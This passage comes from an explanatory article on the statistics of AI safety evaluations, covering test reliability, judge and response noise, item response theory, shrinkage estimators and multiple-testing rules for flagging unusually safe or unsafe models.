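Adams reports a rule of thumb among psychometricians, who ask for a reliability of 0.9 before drawing conclusions about individuals and accept 0.7 to 0.8 for groups. In Adams's simulations, some doctors stand out from the average at 0.7, but significant differences between pairs start to appear at 0.9. Similarly, in the example with 400 separate prompts per model, only about one pair of models in seven has a true gap larger than the 4.2 points that the test can detect. With 2,025 prompts, the detectable gap is 1.8 points, and about half of the pairs exceed it. How much reliability an evaluator needs also depends on how serious it would be to put a model in the wrong category.

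These prompt counts are rough because the estimate of R is imprecise. With 20 models, the interval for R of 0.38 to 0.83 means that a reliability of 0.9 could take about 730 to 5,900 prompts. The formula also assumes that the new prompts are as independent as the old ones. If an evaluator lengthens the test by rewording each request ten times, and the rewordings are as similar as Qiu's maths templates, it would take about 15,500 prompts to match the precision of 2,025 independent ones.

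### Prompts, repeated responses or more judges

An evaluator can spend money on more prompts, more responses to each prompt, or more judges. The right mix depends on where the noise comes from. Up to here the judge has been a fixed part of the test, but conclusions about which model is safer should preferably survive a change to another suitable judge. An R that counts changes of judge as a source of error is a generalizability coefficient. With $n$ shared prompts, $K$ responses to each and $J$ judges, the noise variance is roughly

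$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nK}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ reflects how much models differ in which prompts they fail, $\sigma^2_{\text{response}}$ is the randomness of single responses, and $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ reflects how much judges disagree about the gaps between models. A judge that adds the same number of points to every score contributes nothing to $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$. The full formula also has a term for a judge's errors on single responses, which shrinks as prompts or judges are added. A D-study, short for "decision study", uses estimates of these variances to predict the coefficient for tests that nobody has run yet.

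Suppose that the example's models are tested on the same prompts, that the between-model variance is 4.0, and that the noise variances are 180 for prompts, 360 for responses and 1.0 for judges, all in squared points. Divided by 400 prompts, the prompt and response variances add up to the earlier noise of 1.35. The response variance is twice the prompt variance, as Wang found on MATH500. The judge variance means that switching judges typically moves a model by about 1 point relative to the others. The table compares ways of using 1,600 labels per model.

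| Design | Responses per model | Labels per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 1 response each, 1 judge | 400 | 400 | 0.63 |
| 400 prompts, 4 responses each, 1 judge | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.70 |
| 400 prompts, 1 response each, 4 judges | 400 | 1,600 | 0.71 |
| 1,600 prompts, 1 response each, 1 judge | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.75 |
| 800 prompts, 1 response each, 2 judges | 800 | 1,600 | 0.77 |

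For a given number of responses, new prompts are always at least as good as repeated ones, because each new prompt brings a new response too. Repeating prompts makes sense when they are scarce, for example when only a few experts can write them. A few prompts also need more than one response to estimate $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{response}}$ separately, because with one response per prompt, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a model's lasting weakness on a prompt looks the same as bad luck.

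The judge term contains no $n$, so with one judge the coefficient can never exceed $4/(4+1)=0.80$, however many prompts the test has. Anand measured this ceiling on real benchmarks of chatbot quality, using 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5. For MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the ceiling was 0.60 with nine judges, including one deliberately weak and one outdated, and 0.80 with six current ones. Three of the four question sets had ceilings above 0.8 with the current judges, so a single good judge is often enough. Near the ceiling, adding a second judge improves reliability as much as adding many questions. With MT-Bench's original scoring instructions, two judges and 30 questions gave the same reliability, 0.75, as one judge and 77 questions.

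Better instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. MT-Bench's own instructions, which include reference answers and a 10-point scale, cut the number needed for a coefficient of 0.8 from 18 to 3, compared with a general rubric. Asking judges to choose the better of two responses raised the ceiling to 0.986, but a response won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. Safety evaluators could also use these comparisons if they show each pair in both orders, but the comparisons wouldn't give them an unsafe rate.

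Anand's numbers come from quality ratings, and safe-or-unsafe labels may have different ceilings. Evaluators can measure their own ceilings in a pilot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot with a broad set of plausible judges, followed by checks of how the results change when each judge is left out and, where possible, a comparison with human labels. Human labels are important because adding judges averages out only the errors on which they differ. If all the judges are too harsh on one lab's style of refusal, their shared error inflates the coefficient and counts as a true difference. Judges from the same developer may also not be fully independent. In a further test with five open-weight judges, Anand found about 2.2 times as much disagreement between model families as within them.

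Repeated requests can also return stored copies of earlier answers instead of new ones. When Anand repeated requests to the judges, the service he used at first did this for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### How much one response per prompt can miss

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much models' responses to the same harmful request vary. Larsen ran 876 requests 20 times each on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. An AI judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label over the 20 runs.

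For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a smaller number of runs gave the same label as the majority of all 20. One response matched 92.5% of the time, three responses 95.1%, five 96.3% and ten 97.8%. Temperature made a large difference. A single response matched the majority of five runs at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat too high because the smaller samples were drawn from the same runs as the majority.

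Larsen concludes that single-response tests are unreliable and recommends at least three responses per prompt in most cases. This is good advice for learning how a model handles a particular request, but it doesn't apply to unsafe rates, which average over hundreds of prompts. An unusually bad response to one prompt tends to cancel against an unusually good response to another, and one response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the true rate. Labeling each prompt by the majority of its responses biases the estimate. For example, a model that fails every prompt 10% of the time would almost always be labeled "safe", so its estimated unsafe rate would be near 0%.

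Larsen's data also allow a rough estimate of how much repeating each prompt could reduce the error. For Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 5.6% of the responses to a prompt differed from that prompt's most common label. If partial compliance counts as unsafe, response noise accounts for at most a little over a third of the variance of a single score, and differences between prompts account for the rest. Even unlimited repetition would therefore cut the standard error of the model's unsafe rate by at most about a fifth. Repetition helps more when models are compared on the same prompts, as in Wang's paired comparisons.

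Some of the changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to a prompt at temperature 0 in 154 cases, and the judge labeled them inconsistently in 9. For Llama, this happened in 1 of 643 cases. The instability was also concentrated in certain topics, and Larsen classed 89% of the copyright requests as unstable but none of those about self-harm. All four models are small, and larger ones may be more or less consistent.

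### Short tests with well-chosen prompts

Prompts that nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails, add little to the comparison. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, finds the useful ones. It gives each prompt a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which is how sharply the prompt divides safer models from less safe ones, and models the probability of a safe response from a model of ability $\theta$ as

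$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The prompt's information is then $a^2P(1-P)$. An adaptive test starts with a guess at the model's ability, gives the model the most informative prompt for that ability, updates the guess, and repeats. A fixed short test uses the same set of informative prompts for all models.

Spagliardi and colleagues tried both the adaptive test and fixed sets on six safety benchmarks, calibrating the prompts on some models and testing on ten others. On every benchmark where the adaptive test could reach a rank correlation of 0.9 with the full results, it used at least 80% fewer prompts. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, it used 99.9% fewer. Fixed sets used 80% to 99.8% fewer. These methods work better when prompts differ widely in discrimination, because a few prompts then provide most of the information.

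Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared adaptively chosen prompts with random subsets of the same size, which makes the savings look less dramatic. On three benchmarks, ten chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. If error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, the ten chosen prompts were about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. This gain is useful but accounts for little of the 97% to 99% cost reduction that the study reports. Most of that reduction was possible because the models differed so much that a small random sample could also rank them fairly well.

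The adaptive test's advantage over random subsets also fades as tests get longer. It was 4% to 21% at 25 prompts, but at 50 prompts random subsets estimated the full score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for a combined score from all eight. With 25 prompts, the adaptive test's error was 22% lower, and random subsets needed about 55 prompts to match it. The two methods converged beyond 100 prompts. A likely reason the advantage fades is that the most informative prompts run out. The adaptive test also has to convert an ability estimate into a score, and adding prompts doesn't remove the errors this introduces.

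Choosing prompts by their past results also lets luck affect the selection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the model to half of their cohort and picked the 25 AdvBench prompts that discriminated best. In the other half, these prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

Both studies measure success by how well a short test reproduces the full benchmark, so the short test inherits the full benchmark's noise. Neither study shows that a short test would separate 20 similar models. The example needs 2,025 prompts for a reliability of 0.9, and that number would fall only if some prompts separated those models much better than others. Calibration can also leave gaps in what a test covers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every prompt on which all the models behaved alike, because such prompts don't measure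 differences within the group. If a new model fails on a prompt that all earlier models handled safely, a test built this way will miss the failure.

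## Correcting each score by shrinking it toward the average

A model at either end of a safety table usually got there partly by luck. In the example, a model with a measured unsafe rate of 15% could have a true rate of 13% and an unlucky set of prompts, or a true rate of 17% and a lucky set. Bad luck is the more likely explanation, because the true rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, so far more models have a true rate near 13% than near 17%.

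If true rates and errors both follow bell curves, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 14.7%, while the true rate of the model that gets it will average about 13.0%. The lowest score will average 5.3%, and that model's true rate will average about 7.0%.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of capability leaderboards, calls the exaggeration in the leader's score the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In a safety table, the model with the lowest unsafe rate looks safer than it is. Frequent new records add to the exaggeration. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and each new leader had to beat a score that luck had probably already raised.

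### The correction

An evaluator can remove the exaggeration, on average, by moving each score toward the group average:

$$\text{corrected score}=\text{average}+R\times(\text{observed score}-\text{average})$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. With R at 0.64, the model at 15% moves to $10+0.64\times5=13.2\%$.

R is the right multiplier because the corrected score is a weighted average of two estimates. The model's own score has an error variance of 2.25. The group average is also an estimate of the model's true rate, although a crude one, and its error variance is the between-model variance, 4.0. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives the model's own score a weight of

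$$\frac{1/2.25}{1/2.25+1/4.0}=0.64$$

which is R. For bell curves this is exactly Bayes's rule, and the variance that remains is

$$\text{between-model variance}\times(1-R)=4.0\times0.36=1.44$$

The corrected score of 13.2% has a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a 95% interval of about 10.8% to 15.6%, which is narrower than the ordinary interval of 11.5% to 18.5% around the raw score of 15%. Statisticians call the method empirical Bayes because the evaluator estimates the distribution of true rates from the group's own scores.

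Shrinkage cuts the average squared error from 2.25 to 1.44, as much as testing every model on 625 prompts instead of 400 would. It doesn't change the ranking when all models have the same number of prompts, since every score moves the same fraction of the way toward the average. The corrected scores understate how much the models vary, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points compared with 2.0 for the true rates.

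If the models are tested on the same prompts, R is higher (0.78 with the error correlation of 0.4 used earlier) and the model at 15% moves only to 13.9%. Shrinkage can't remove the error that all the models share, which would be about 1 point here and would shift every score in the same direction.

### Stein's result and the baseball players

The argument so far assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve. Shrinkage can help without that assumption. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that anyone estimating three or more averages can do better, in total squared error, than by using each average as it is. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), gave a simple formula for doing so. It shrinks the scores toward any value fixed in advance. A later version for four or more scores shrinks them toward their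 own average $\bar x$. For $M$ scores $x_i$ with the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, it is

$$\bar x+\left(1-\frac{(M-3)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_j(x_j-\bar x)^2}\right)(x_i-\bar x)$$

In the example, the multiplier is $1-17\times2.25/118.75=0.68$, so 15% becomes 13.4%. The multiplier is slightly larger than R because the formula has $M-3$ where the simple estimate of R has $M-1$. With $M-1$, dividing by a noisy estimate of the variance would shrink the scores too much on average.

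If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the shrunken scores have a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true rates are. The improvement is large when the true rates are close together and becomes tiny as they spread apart.

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the method to predict the batting averages of 18 major-league players for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 at-bats. The early averages had a mean of .265 and were much noisier than the safety scores in the example. On a scale that made the noise equal for all players, the formula kept only 21% of each player's distance from the mean.

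| Player | First 45 at-bats | Corrected | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .268 | .263 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The correction cut the total squared error on the adjusted scale from 17.56 to 5.01, and the typical miss in ordinary batting averages from about .065 to about .035. The corrected figure was closer for 15 of the 18 players. One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included as an unusually good hitter to make the test harder. His .346 was slightly closer to the raw .400 than to the corrected .290. Efron and Morris (1977) later stressed that the expected gain doesn't depend on the players' true abilities.

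That promise covers only the total. As Efron and Morris warn, the expected squared error for one unit among $k$ can be about $k/4$ times that of the raw score, or five times for 20 models. The model most at risk is one that differs greatly from an otherwise similar group. Suppose a model's true rate is $d$ points from the average. The corrected score then misses by $(1-R)d$ on average and still has some noise, so its expected squared error is

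$$(1-R)^2d^2+R^2\times2.25$$

This is lower than the raw score's 2.25 only if $d$ is below 3.2 points. Under the bell curve, this holds for about 89% of models, so the raw score would be better for about two of the 20. These are the safest and least safe models, which people usually care about most.

### Counts and unequal numbers of prompts

Unsafe responses are counts, and the noise in a count depends on both the true rate and the number of prompts. The beta-binomial model handles both. It assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution, as Adams did for doctors. In the example $\alpha+\beta$ is 224, and an average of 10% makes $\alpha$ 22.4. The corrected score for a model with $x$ unsafe responses to $n$ prompts is then

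$$\frac{\alpha+x}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

This amounts to giving every model 224 extra prompts with an unsafe rate of 10%. A model with 60 unsafe responses out of 400 then scores $82.4/624=13.2\%$, as before. The 95% interval is 10.7% to 16.0%, slightly wider than before because the noise is larger at an unsafe rate of 13% than at 10%.

The weight on a model's own score is again its R, $n/(n+224)$, so a model with fewer prompts moves further. All four models below have a raw score of 15%:

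| Prompts | Unsafe responses | Weight on own score | Corrected score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 10.8% | 7.3% to 14.8% |
| 100 | 15 | 0.31 | 11.5% | 8.3% to 15.2% |
| 400 | 60 | 0.64 | 13.2% | 10.7% to 16.0% |
| 1,600 | 240 | 0.88 | 14.4% | 12.8% to 16.0% |

Shrinkage can also change the ranking when models are tested on different numbers of prompts. A model that scores 13% on 1,600 prompts has a corrected score of 12.6%, which is worse than the corrected score of 11.5% for a model that scores 15% on 100 prompts.

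Real hospital data show how large the effect can be. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, corrected the heart-surgery results of 31 New York hospitals with between 67 and 1,340 patients each. Two had lost nearly the same share of patients (3 of 67 and 35 of 729). On an index where the state average is about zero and lower is worse, the correction moved the smaller hospital from −2.07 to −0.15, which looks almost average, and the larger one from −2.42 to −1.03, which still looks clearly below average.

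This pattern of shrinkage does not have Stein's guarantee. Morris and Lysy explain that when the noise is very unequal, a method that beats the raw scores in total squared error for every possible set of true values must, paradoxically, shrink the best-measured units the most. When they applied such a method to the hospitals, it moved the five with the most patients all the way to the state average. Evaluators with very unequal numbers of prompts per model therefore have to assume that the models form a natural group.

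### Uncertainty about the between-model variance

The simplest form of empirical Bayes treats the estimated between-model variance as exact, but with 20 models the estimate is very imprecise, as the wide interval for R in the previous section showed. The problem is worst when the estimate is zero. Every corrected score is then 10% with an interval of zero width, as if we were certain that the models are equally safe.

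A full Bayesian model avoids this. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, it gives the between-model variance a probability distribution of its own and carries the whole range of plausible values into the results. For bell curves with equal noise, Morris and Lysy show that the remaining variance becomes

$$\text{noise variance}\times R+\mathrm{Var}(R)\times(\text{observed score}-\text{average})^2$$

The first term equals the 1.44 from before if R is 0.64. The second adds uncertainty about R, and it matters most for extreme scores because they move the furthest. Morris and Lysy favour a flat prior, which treats all values of the between-model variance as equally plausible before seeing the data. In the example, this gives an R of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The model at 15% moves to 13.4%, with an interval of about 10.7% to 16.1% that also includes uncertainty in the group average. With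 only five models and the same observed spread, a score that started 4 points from the average would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points after correction, so shrinkage would add no precision.

Hierarchical models extend this approach to benchmarks with several parts. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulated two models of different ability on three question-answering tasks, one of which had few questions. A bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −5.9 to +1.0 points, which included zero, so it failed to detect the real gap. The paper's alternative, a beta-binomial hierarchical model, reduces the noise from the short task. It also uses prior information about the tasks, so part of any gain in precision comes from assumptions.

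If two labs test their models on different benchmarks and no model is tested on both, a hierarchical statistical model will still estimate a difference between the labs' models, but the estimate will come almost entirely from the statistical model's prior assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits such a model to a leaderboard of nine benchmarks, points out that the prior can't replace the missing link in the data. It recommends checking which models and benchmarks are connected before trusting a comparison.

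### Which models belong in one group

Shrinking scores toward a common average assumes that the models are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the scores, the evaluator has no reason to expect any particular model to be safer than another. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's *League tables and their limitations* makes this the default assumption for schools and hospitals, but only after adjusting for known differences such as pupils' earlier attainment or how ill patients were.

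The assumption often fails for a table of AI models. Suppose ten of the 20 models are small open models whose true rates average 11.6%, and the other ten are frontier models (the most capable available) whose true rates average 8.4%. If the standard deviation within each group is 1.2 points, the overall standard deviation is again 2.0 points. But R within a group is only $1.44/(1.44+2.25)=0.39$, and each score should move toward its own group's average. A raw score of 10% then becomes 11.0% for a small open model and 9.0% for a frontier model.

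This correction is more accurate if the grouping is right, but it can give two models with identical test results different scores because they are in different groups. I think that is acceptable in an estimate but hard to defend in a public grade, where a developer can fairly ask to be judged on its own model's responses. Evaluators should at least choose the groups before they see the scores, so that they can't pick a grouping to favour a particular model. Smaller groups also make each average and variance less certain. Grouping by lab raises further problems, which are better discussed with the comparison of labs.

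An evaluator can also shrink each score toward a prediction based on facts such as the model's size and release date, instead of dividing the models into groups. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) used a similar approach to estimate a model's performance on many subgroups of test data, combining each subgroup's own score with a regression prediction. The combination was consistently more precise than either alone, and it matched the raw score when a subgroup was large. According to *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025), the gain comes from a better starting estimate, because a useful prediction leaves less variance unexplained.

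The evaluator may also suspect that there are groups without knowing which models belong to them. Hayashi (2025), in *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling*, argues that the James–Stein formula is unsuitable for such mixtures and builds on a method by Bradley Efron that corrects each score from the pattern of scores around it:

$$\text{corrected score}=x+\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log f(x)$$

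Here $f$ is the distribution of observed scores. A score on the upper slope of a cluster moves down toward that cluster, however far away the overall average is. This works with thousands of genes, where the shape of $f$ is clear, but scores from twenty models are too few to estimate it.

Evaluators can test whether a grouping helps by correcting the scores from half of each model's prompts and checking how well the corrected scores predict the other half, much as Efron and Morris did with the baseball season. In the example, shrinkage should cut the squared prediction error by about 26%, and a much smaller gain would suggest that the assumptions are wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of how much chatbots help beginners with laboratory work, made a comparable check. It fitted statistical models that treated its five tasks separately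 and others that partly pooled them, then selected a partly pooled one based on how well it predicted results left out of the fit.

### Does shrinkage flatter bad models?

The main objection to shrinkage is that it makes bad models look better and good models look worse when there is little evidence about them. For the model with 6 unsafe responses to 40 prompts, the Wilson interval, which uses only that model's results, runs from 7.1% to 29.1%, but the corrected interval stops at 14.8%. The evidence against a true rate of 20% or 25% comes entirely from the other models' results.

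Defenders of shrinkage can reply that the correction is right on average. If the assumptions hold, models that score 15% on 40 prompts have an average true rate of 10.8%, so anyone who believes the raw scores will overestimate the true rates of most of them. The objectors instead average over repeated tests of a single unsafe model. In the example, a model with a true rate of 16% gets an average corrected score of 13.8%, and its 95% interval includes the true rate only about 58% of the time. Both calculations are correct, because the 95% applies to the group as a whole and the bell curve makes a model this unsafe very rare.

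So the dispute is largely about whether such models are that rare. If a few labs skip safety training altogether, some true rates will be far out in the tail, which a heavier-tailed distribution allows for. Replacing the bell curve with a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation barely changes the correction for a score of 15%, which still moves to 13.2%. But if the noise stays at 1.5 points, a score of 20% moves to 18.8% instead of 16.4%. If the true rates seem to form clumps, a mixture of beta distributions can be used instead. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses such mixtures to describe how one system's performance varies across tasks. Twenty scores are rarely enough to tell which shape is right, so it is sensible to try more than one and report whether the answer changes.

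Efron and Morris had a simpler fix: limit how far any score can move. For the baseball players they tried a cap of 0.68 standard errors. Clemente's estimate became .351, very close to his actual .346. In theory this cap keeps 80% of the total gain while reducing the worst expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average. In practice the total improvement was somewhat smaller than without a cap, and the estimate for Thurman Munson, which was already the least accurate, got worse. The same cap would keep the 15% model's score from dropping below about 14.0%.

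Squared error is also a questionable measure of harm. It lets a smaller error on one model make up for a larger error on another, a trade that Morris and Lysy doubt hospital administrators would accept. James and Stein showed that their result also holds under some other measures of error. But squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and for a safety evaluator, underestimating an unsafe rate is usually worse. If each point of underestimation is four times as bad as a point of overestimation, the best single figure to report is the 80th percentile of the corrected distribution. For the model at 15%, this is 14.2% instead of 13.2%.

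With shrinkage, a developer with a bad model would do better with a short test, because less evidence leaves the score closer to the average. Requiring a minimum number of prompts would remove most of this advantage. Shrinkage also assumes that the number of prompts is unrelated to how safe a model is, which may be false if developers control access. For a pass mark, I would use the upper end of the uncorrected interval, so that a developer needs more evidence to pass. This matters even more for rare failures, which shrinkage can hide.

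Corrected scores are still the better guide to how far apart the models probably are, so evaluators should publish them next to the raw ones. The entry for the example model could read "60 unsafe out of 400, raw 15.0%, corrected 13.2% (10.7% to 16.0%)", with a note listing the models in the group. Anyone who disagrees with the grouping can then redo the correction from the counts.

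## Counting the models that can be separated from the average

Corrected scores show roughly how far apart the models are, but a customer or regulator often wants to know which models are clearly safer or less safe than the rest. A model counts as an outlier if its true rate is credibly above or below the group average. The gap can be small, since a long enough test can separate a model at 10.5% from an average of 10%. The number of outliers in a table therefore depends on the test's reliability, R, and on how much evidence the evaluator demands.

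### Two rules for flagging a model

The raw-score test flags a model if its score is more than 1.96 standard errors from the average. In the example, that is 2.9 points, so the test flags a model with either 28 or fewer or 52 or more unsafe responses out of 400.

The corrected-interval test flags a model if the 95% interval around its shrunken score from the previous section excludes the average. In the example, this interval extends 2.35 points each way. The shrunken score is 0.64 times as far from the average as the raw score, so the raw score must be at least $2.35/0.64=3.7$ points from the average for the model to be flagged. This corresponds to 25 or fewer unsafe responses, or 55 or more.

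An evaluator can work out how many models each test should flag before running the benchmark. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the observed scores, 2.5 points in the example. By the definition of R, the standard error is $s\sqrt{1-R}$, so the raw-score test flags scores more than $1.96\sqrt{1-R}$ observed standard deviations from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected share of models is

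$$2\left[1-\Phi\left(1.96\sqrt{1-R}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

For the corrected-interval test, the between-model variance is $Rs^2$, so the corrected score has a remaining standard deviation of $s\sqrt{R(1-R)}$. The test flags a model if $R$ times its raw distance from the average exceeds 1.96 times that. Dividing both sides by $Rs$ gives a threshold of $1.96\sqrt{(1-R)/R}$ observed standard deviations, and the expected share is

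$$2\left[1-\Phi\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{R}}\right)\right]$$

With R at 0.64, these formulas give 24% and 14%, or about 4.8 and 2.8 of the 20 models. The next table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities. Its prompt counts apply when each model gets separate prompts and the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Reliability | Prompts per model | Flags by raw-score test | Flags by corrected-interval test |
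|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 225 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.64 | 400 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 525 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 900 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 2,025 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| 0.95 | 4,275 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

Even at a reliability of 0.9, the tests leave about half the models unflagged, because many true rates in a bell curve are close to the average. Using the same prompts for every model also helps the tests flag more of them. With the error correlation of 0.4 used earlier and the same observed spread, the raw-score test would flag about 7.2 models and the corrected-interval test about 6.1.

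The two tests differ most when reliability is low. As R approaches zero, the raw-score test still flags one model in 20, while the corrected-interval test flags almost none. For a model at the raw-score test's threshold, the corrected score is $1.96\sqrt{R}$ of that score's standard deviations from the average. In the example, this leaves a 6% chance that the model's true score is on the other side of the average. At an R of 0.05, the chance would be 33%.

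*Incorporating statistical uncertainty in the use of physician cost profiles* (Adams, McGlynn and colleagues, 2010) used a raw-score test to compare the costs of 8,689 Massachusetts doctors with the average for each doctor's specialty. The test flagged 25.2% of the doctors. A companion study, *Physician Cost Profiling* (Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2010), estimated reliability using claims from the same four health plans, and its estimates can be used to check the formula. Gastroenterologists had a median reliability of 0.79, for which the formula predicts that the test would flag 37%, and it flagged 38%. Vascular surgeons had a median reliability of 0.05, for which the formula predicts 5.6%, and the test flagged 5.1% (3 out of 59). It would have flagged 5% if there were no real differences, so those three flags are very weak evidence about the surgeons concerned.

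Health plans normally used a cruder method, labeling the cheapest quarter of doctors low-cost and the most expensive quarter high-cost. There is always a cheapest quarter, even if all the doctors are identical. Of the 4,368 doctors in the two outer quarters, 54% did not differ significantly from the average for their specialty. Similarly, a safety table that highlights its five best and five worst models will highlight ten models even if all of them are equally safe.

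All these counts assume bell curves and known variances. They are also averages, so a single table can easily differ from them. When the corrected-interval test is expected to flag 2.8 models, it would still flag none in about one table in 20. The estimate of R is uncertain too, and its 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.83 corresponds to anywhere from 0.2 to 7.5 expected flags. The choice of estimation method adds more uncertainty. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* calls the variation between methods "a significant concern", although its case studies used only two sets of measures from one health system.

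### Twenty tests at once

Testing 20 models gives 20 chances of a false alarm. If all the true rates were equal, the raw-score test would have a 5% chance of flagging each model. It would flag one model on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 models, each is tested at the 0.25% level, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.02 and the required distance in the example from 2.9 points to 4.5. A model is then flagged only if it gives 21 or fewer unsafe responses, or 59 or more. If all 20 models were equal, the chance of any false flag would be at most 5%. But the correction also removes most of the true flags, leaving about 1.4 of the original 4.8.

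This correction is probably too strict for the example. It protects against the possibility that all the models are equal, which the observed spread of 2.5 points makes very unlikely. If the true rates follow a bell curve, no model is exactly average, so a flag is wrong only if it puts a model on the wrong side of the average. About 2% of the raw-score test's flags would do this, or roughly one flag in every nine or ten tables.

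An evaluator can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false flags among all models flagged. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Compute a p-value for each model, which is the probability that a model with an average true rate would score at least this far from the average.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with $0.05\times1/20$, the next with $0.05\times2/20$, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.
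4. Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its limit, and flag that model and all those before it.

Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and that none of the others is below its limit. The limits for these four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure flags three models. The Bonferroni limit is 0.0025 for every model, which flags only one. On average, the procedure would flag about two of the 20 models in the example. Its advantage over Bonferroni grows when there are more real differences, because each time a model passes, the next model faces a higher limit.

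Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening, where a flag leads to further testing and a false one does little harm. It also suits large numbers of tests. An evaluator who tests 20 models in each of ten hazard categories runs 200 tests and should expect ten false flags at the 5% level if there are no real differences. Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.00025, which few real differences could reach with 40 prompts per category. Bonferroni is better when a single false flag does serious damage, for example when a regulator publicly names a model as unusually unsafe.

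People on different sides of a decision worry about different errors. Adams and colleagues point out that doctors want few false flags because a high-cost label can damage their reputation and income, while health plans worry more about missing doctors who really are expensive. Raising the significance level from 5% to 20% increased the share of doctors flagged from 25.2% to 42.1%. In the safety example, the same change would increase the expected number of flags from 4.8 to 8.8. Developers and their customers could disagree in the same way.

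A rule that ignores noise can have a high false discovery rate. *Missing data and chance variation in public reporting of cancer stage* simulated a bonus scheme for 209 local health bodies in England that rewarded those diagnosing at least 60% of tumours at an early stage. In a single year, 40 would appear to reach the target but only 21 of them would have a long-run rate that high, so 47% of the successes would be false. With two and a half years of data, which raised reliability to at least 0.7 for most of the health bodies, 11 of 34 successes would be false. With nine years of data and a reliability of 0.9, 5 of 30 would be false.

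A model can be significantly better than the average of a very unsafe group and still be unsafe, so the average may not be the right thing to compare it with. *On the accuracy of classifying hospitals on their performance measures* (He, Selck and Normand, 2014) describes a more flexible rule, which flags a unit if the probability that its true value exceeds a chosen threshold is high enough. Suppose an evaluator considers a true rate above 12% a problem. The example model with a raw score of 15% has a corrected score of 13.2% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the probability that its true rate is above 12% is 84%. If the evaluator requires a probability of 90%, the model is flagged only if its raw score is at least about 15.5%.

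### Models without a flag

A model without a flag isn't necessarily average. In the example, about six of the 20 models should have a true rate more than 2 points from the average, and the raw-score test should flag only about half of those six. A model with a true rate of 13% has roughly an even chance of not being flagged. Unflagged models are "not separated from the average", a label that describes the strength of the evidence and can change with a longer test.

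To show that a model is close to average, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the scores, the evaluator should choose a margin, which is the largest difference from the average that is too small to matter. The evaluator then assumes that the model's true rate lies outside the margin and tests this assumption in both directions, with a 5% error rate for each. In practice, the model passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

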